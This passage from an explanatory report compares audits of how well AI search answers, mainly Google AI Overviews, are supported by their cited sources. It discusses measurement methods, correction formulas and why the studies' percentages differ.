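Other problems make the 11.0% too high. Of the 9,449 incorrect or omitted claims, 5,658 came from Overviews that cited at least one social media or video page, which the software had not read. Xu and colleagues calculate that if those pages supported all 5,658 claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. It couldn't fall that far under their own definitions, because a claim that one page contradicts and another supports is "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Counting only the omitted claims among the 5,658 as supported gives a minimum of about 6.7%.

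Some cited pages had also changed by the time the software saved them, hours or days after Google showed the Overview. This happened often in the Climate category, where most searches were about the weather and Google was showing live temperatures and forecasts. In that category, 48% of claims had support, but it had only 128 Overviews, so it had little effect on the total.

### What an outside auditor cannot see

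An auditor sees the pages Google cites but not the passages the model received. The audit therefore measures whether the cited pages support the answer, which is narrower than faithfulness to everything retrieved. A claim labelled "omitted" may come from a page that Google retrieved but didn't cite, which Amani and colleagues found was common in other companies' products. It may also come from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts that Overviews draw on, or the model may have made it up.

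The auditor also can't be sure which version of a page the system read. If the page was edited after Google last copied it, the edit may have removed the evidence for a faithful claim or added evidence for an invented one. Repeating the search doesn't help, because the Overview usually changes. When the same search produced an Overview on two different dates, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the set of cited pages was identical in only 0.24%.

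Nobody has marked the gold rationale for a trending search, so the auditor can't calculate evidence coverage. The auditor also can't score completeness without a list of needed facts. When a claim is unsupported, the auditor can't tell whether the retriever failed to return the evidence or the generator failed to use it.

Google could resolve the first two problems with its own logs. Xu and colleagues recommend that Google give independent researchers structured access to data for audits.

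### Why other audits of Overviews found less support

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran 3,610 health questions through Google in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote marking criteria for each question. The researchers checked 12,175 cited statements with HallOumi, an openly available classifier, which classified only 47.1% as supported by the cited pages.

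HallOumi was stricter than people. On a sample of 100 statements, human coders judged 67 supported and HallOumi judged 54 supported. The published figures imply that HallOumi accepted 51 of the coders' 67 supported statements (a sensitivity of 0.761) and rejected 30 of their 33 unsupported ones (a specificity of 0.909). A standard formula uses these rates to correct the total:

corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

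= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

This matches the 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. Their 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

Even after the correction, 43% of the cited statements lacked support, compared with 11% of claims in the earlier audit. The focus on health doesn't explain the gap, since only 5% of the earlier audit's health claims were unsupported, although they came from just 74 Overviews. The HealthBench questions were much longer, averaging 44 words. HallOumi compared each statement with the pages cited for it, while Grok could find support on any page the Overview cited. The audits also covered different content. One unsupported statement in the health audit told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which Grok would probably have excluded because it was instructed to leave out advice.

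A third audit scored whole answers. Oumi, the start-up behind HallOumi, ran 4,326 searches for the *New York Times* using short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers when Overviews ran on Gemini 2, and 56% after Google switched to Gemini 3. Google responded that the study had "serious holes", The Decoder reports. The 56% is far higher than 11%, but close to the 58.1% of Overviews in Xu and colleagues' data that had at least one unsupported claim.

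### Citation recall and precision in 2023

Auditors were measuring support in AI search products before AI Overviews existed. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge answers from four of them, using 1,450 queries that ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They defined two measures:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / sentences that need support

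citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Every sentence about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic". Annotators used the "according to" test to judge it.

A citation that supports only part of a sentence normally gets no credit. However, it counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support the whole sentence and no single citation does. For example, if a sentence states that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit, both citations count. TREC's weighted versions instead give half credit for partial support.

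If that sentence opens a three-sentence answer, the second sentence cites one irrelevant page, and the third cites nothing, then citation recall is 1/3 and citation precision is 2/3.

These are the results for the four products. The last column is the average rating, out of 5, of how helpful and informative the answers seemed.

| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
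|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat lowers the average recall a good deal. Without it, the average would be 65.0%.

Three annotators each judged a sample of 250 answers, and pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgement, before any correction for chance.

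Products with more precise citations tended to be rated less useful (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some products copied more from their sources, which kept their citations precise even when the text did not answer the question. Bing Chat, for example, copied sentences about biological evolution when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation rests on only four products, whose usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points. The correlation also doesn't show that users of any one product prefer its badly cited answers.

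It is tempting to conclude that support rose from 51.5% in 2023 to 89.0% in 2026. The figures can't show this, because almost everything about the two audits was different:

| | 2023 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Four AI search engines | Google AI Overviews |
| Queries | Mostly questions, many open-ended | Trending searches, half about sport |
| Unit | Sentence | Single claim |
| Evidence | Pages cited in the sentence | Any page cited in the Overview |
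| Judge | People | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |

The unit alone could account for much of the difference, since if 89% of single claims were supported, only about 70% of sentences with three independent claims would be fully supported. Measuring a trend would require the same queries, unit and judge each time. Oumi's two rounds come closer to this, but their percentages cover only correct answers, and Google's upgrade changed which answers were correct.

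### Audits that count something else

Two widely quoted audits of AI search measured different things. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested eight search tools. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

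The tools in the Tow Center's test answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. These rates measure how often a tool misidentified the source of a given text, whereas a support score measures whether a cited source backs a claim. A tool could therefore fail the test and still cite good evidence for its own answers. Many of the links were also broken, which does affect support. For Grok 3, 154 of the citations from its 200 queries led to error pages.

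The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a broader audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. They considered including AI Overviews, but Google often didn't show one for current news. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion and context.

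The study has two headline percentages:

- **45%** is the share of answers with at least one significant issue on any of these criteria. An answer with perfect citations can be among them if it lacks context.
- **31%** is the share with a significant sourcing issue. That includes claims the cited source didn't support, but also answers with no links and answers that credited the wrong organisation.

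Gemini accounted for 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing issues. These issues appeared in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants combined. Much of Gemini's problem was missing links, since 42% of its answers had no direct source. The prompt may also have contributed, because each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own content where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to it.

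Neither percentage is a share of claims, so neither can be compared with the 11%. The ratings also come from organisations with a stake in how AI companies use their work. However, the broadcasters hid the assistants' names from the journalists and checked the significant issues those journalists reported.

### SourceCheckup: comparing an automatic judge with doctors

SourceCheckup automatically audits medical answers. It generates medical questions, splits each model's answers into statements, and has GPT-4 decide whether the cited sources support them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven models and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and almost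 half of answers were not fully supported.

The preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) compared the automatic judge with doctors on 284 pairs. The judge's verdicts matched the doctors' consensus on 88.0% of them, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85.2% on average. The preprint concludes that the judge performs as well as experts.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a consensus removes many individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single doctor. Suppose three doctors each label 92% of pairs correctly and make mistakes independently. Any two would agree on 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 85% of pairs, as in the study. Their majority would be right on about 98% of pairs, and a fourth doctor of equal skill would agree with it on about 90%. The judge's 88.0% is slightly below that. This comparison is rough because real mistakes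 tend to cluster on difficult pairs, but the judge seems close to expert level.

### When the source is wrong

The doctors and the automatic judge checked only support, so both would accept a false statement if its source contained it. The EBU and the BBC found several cases of unsuitable sources. In one, Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, and part of the answer stated as fact that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. The claim came from a satirical column, but a support judge could correctly accept it because the column contains it.

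*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Support scores measure only whether the source supports the claim.

Rating the sources helps with the third, but the result depends on which links they are compared with. On a website credibility scale from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues found that sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results, but the first three links scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources. In the health audit, the cited pages did slightly worse than Google's top five results on four of six quality criteria. Site ratings also can't catch individual errors, because a reputable site can have an outdated page. Xu and colleagues found that source quality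 and support were largely independent, so citing better sites would not by itself make the claims match them.

Agnoli and colleagues tested the content more directly by having GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against the physicians' criteria. For 2,065 Overviews, the criteria named inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of these Overviews made at least one of them. An Overview's share of supported statements had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest.

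Support may still have some bearing on truth. Missing content, which support scores ignore, accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that Overviews lost, and HallOumi's errors would also weaken any correlation. But an auditor who wants to know whether medical answers are safe has to check them against medical knowledge as well as the pages they cite.
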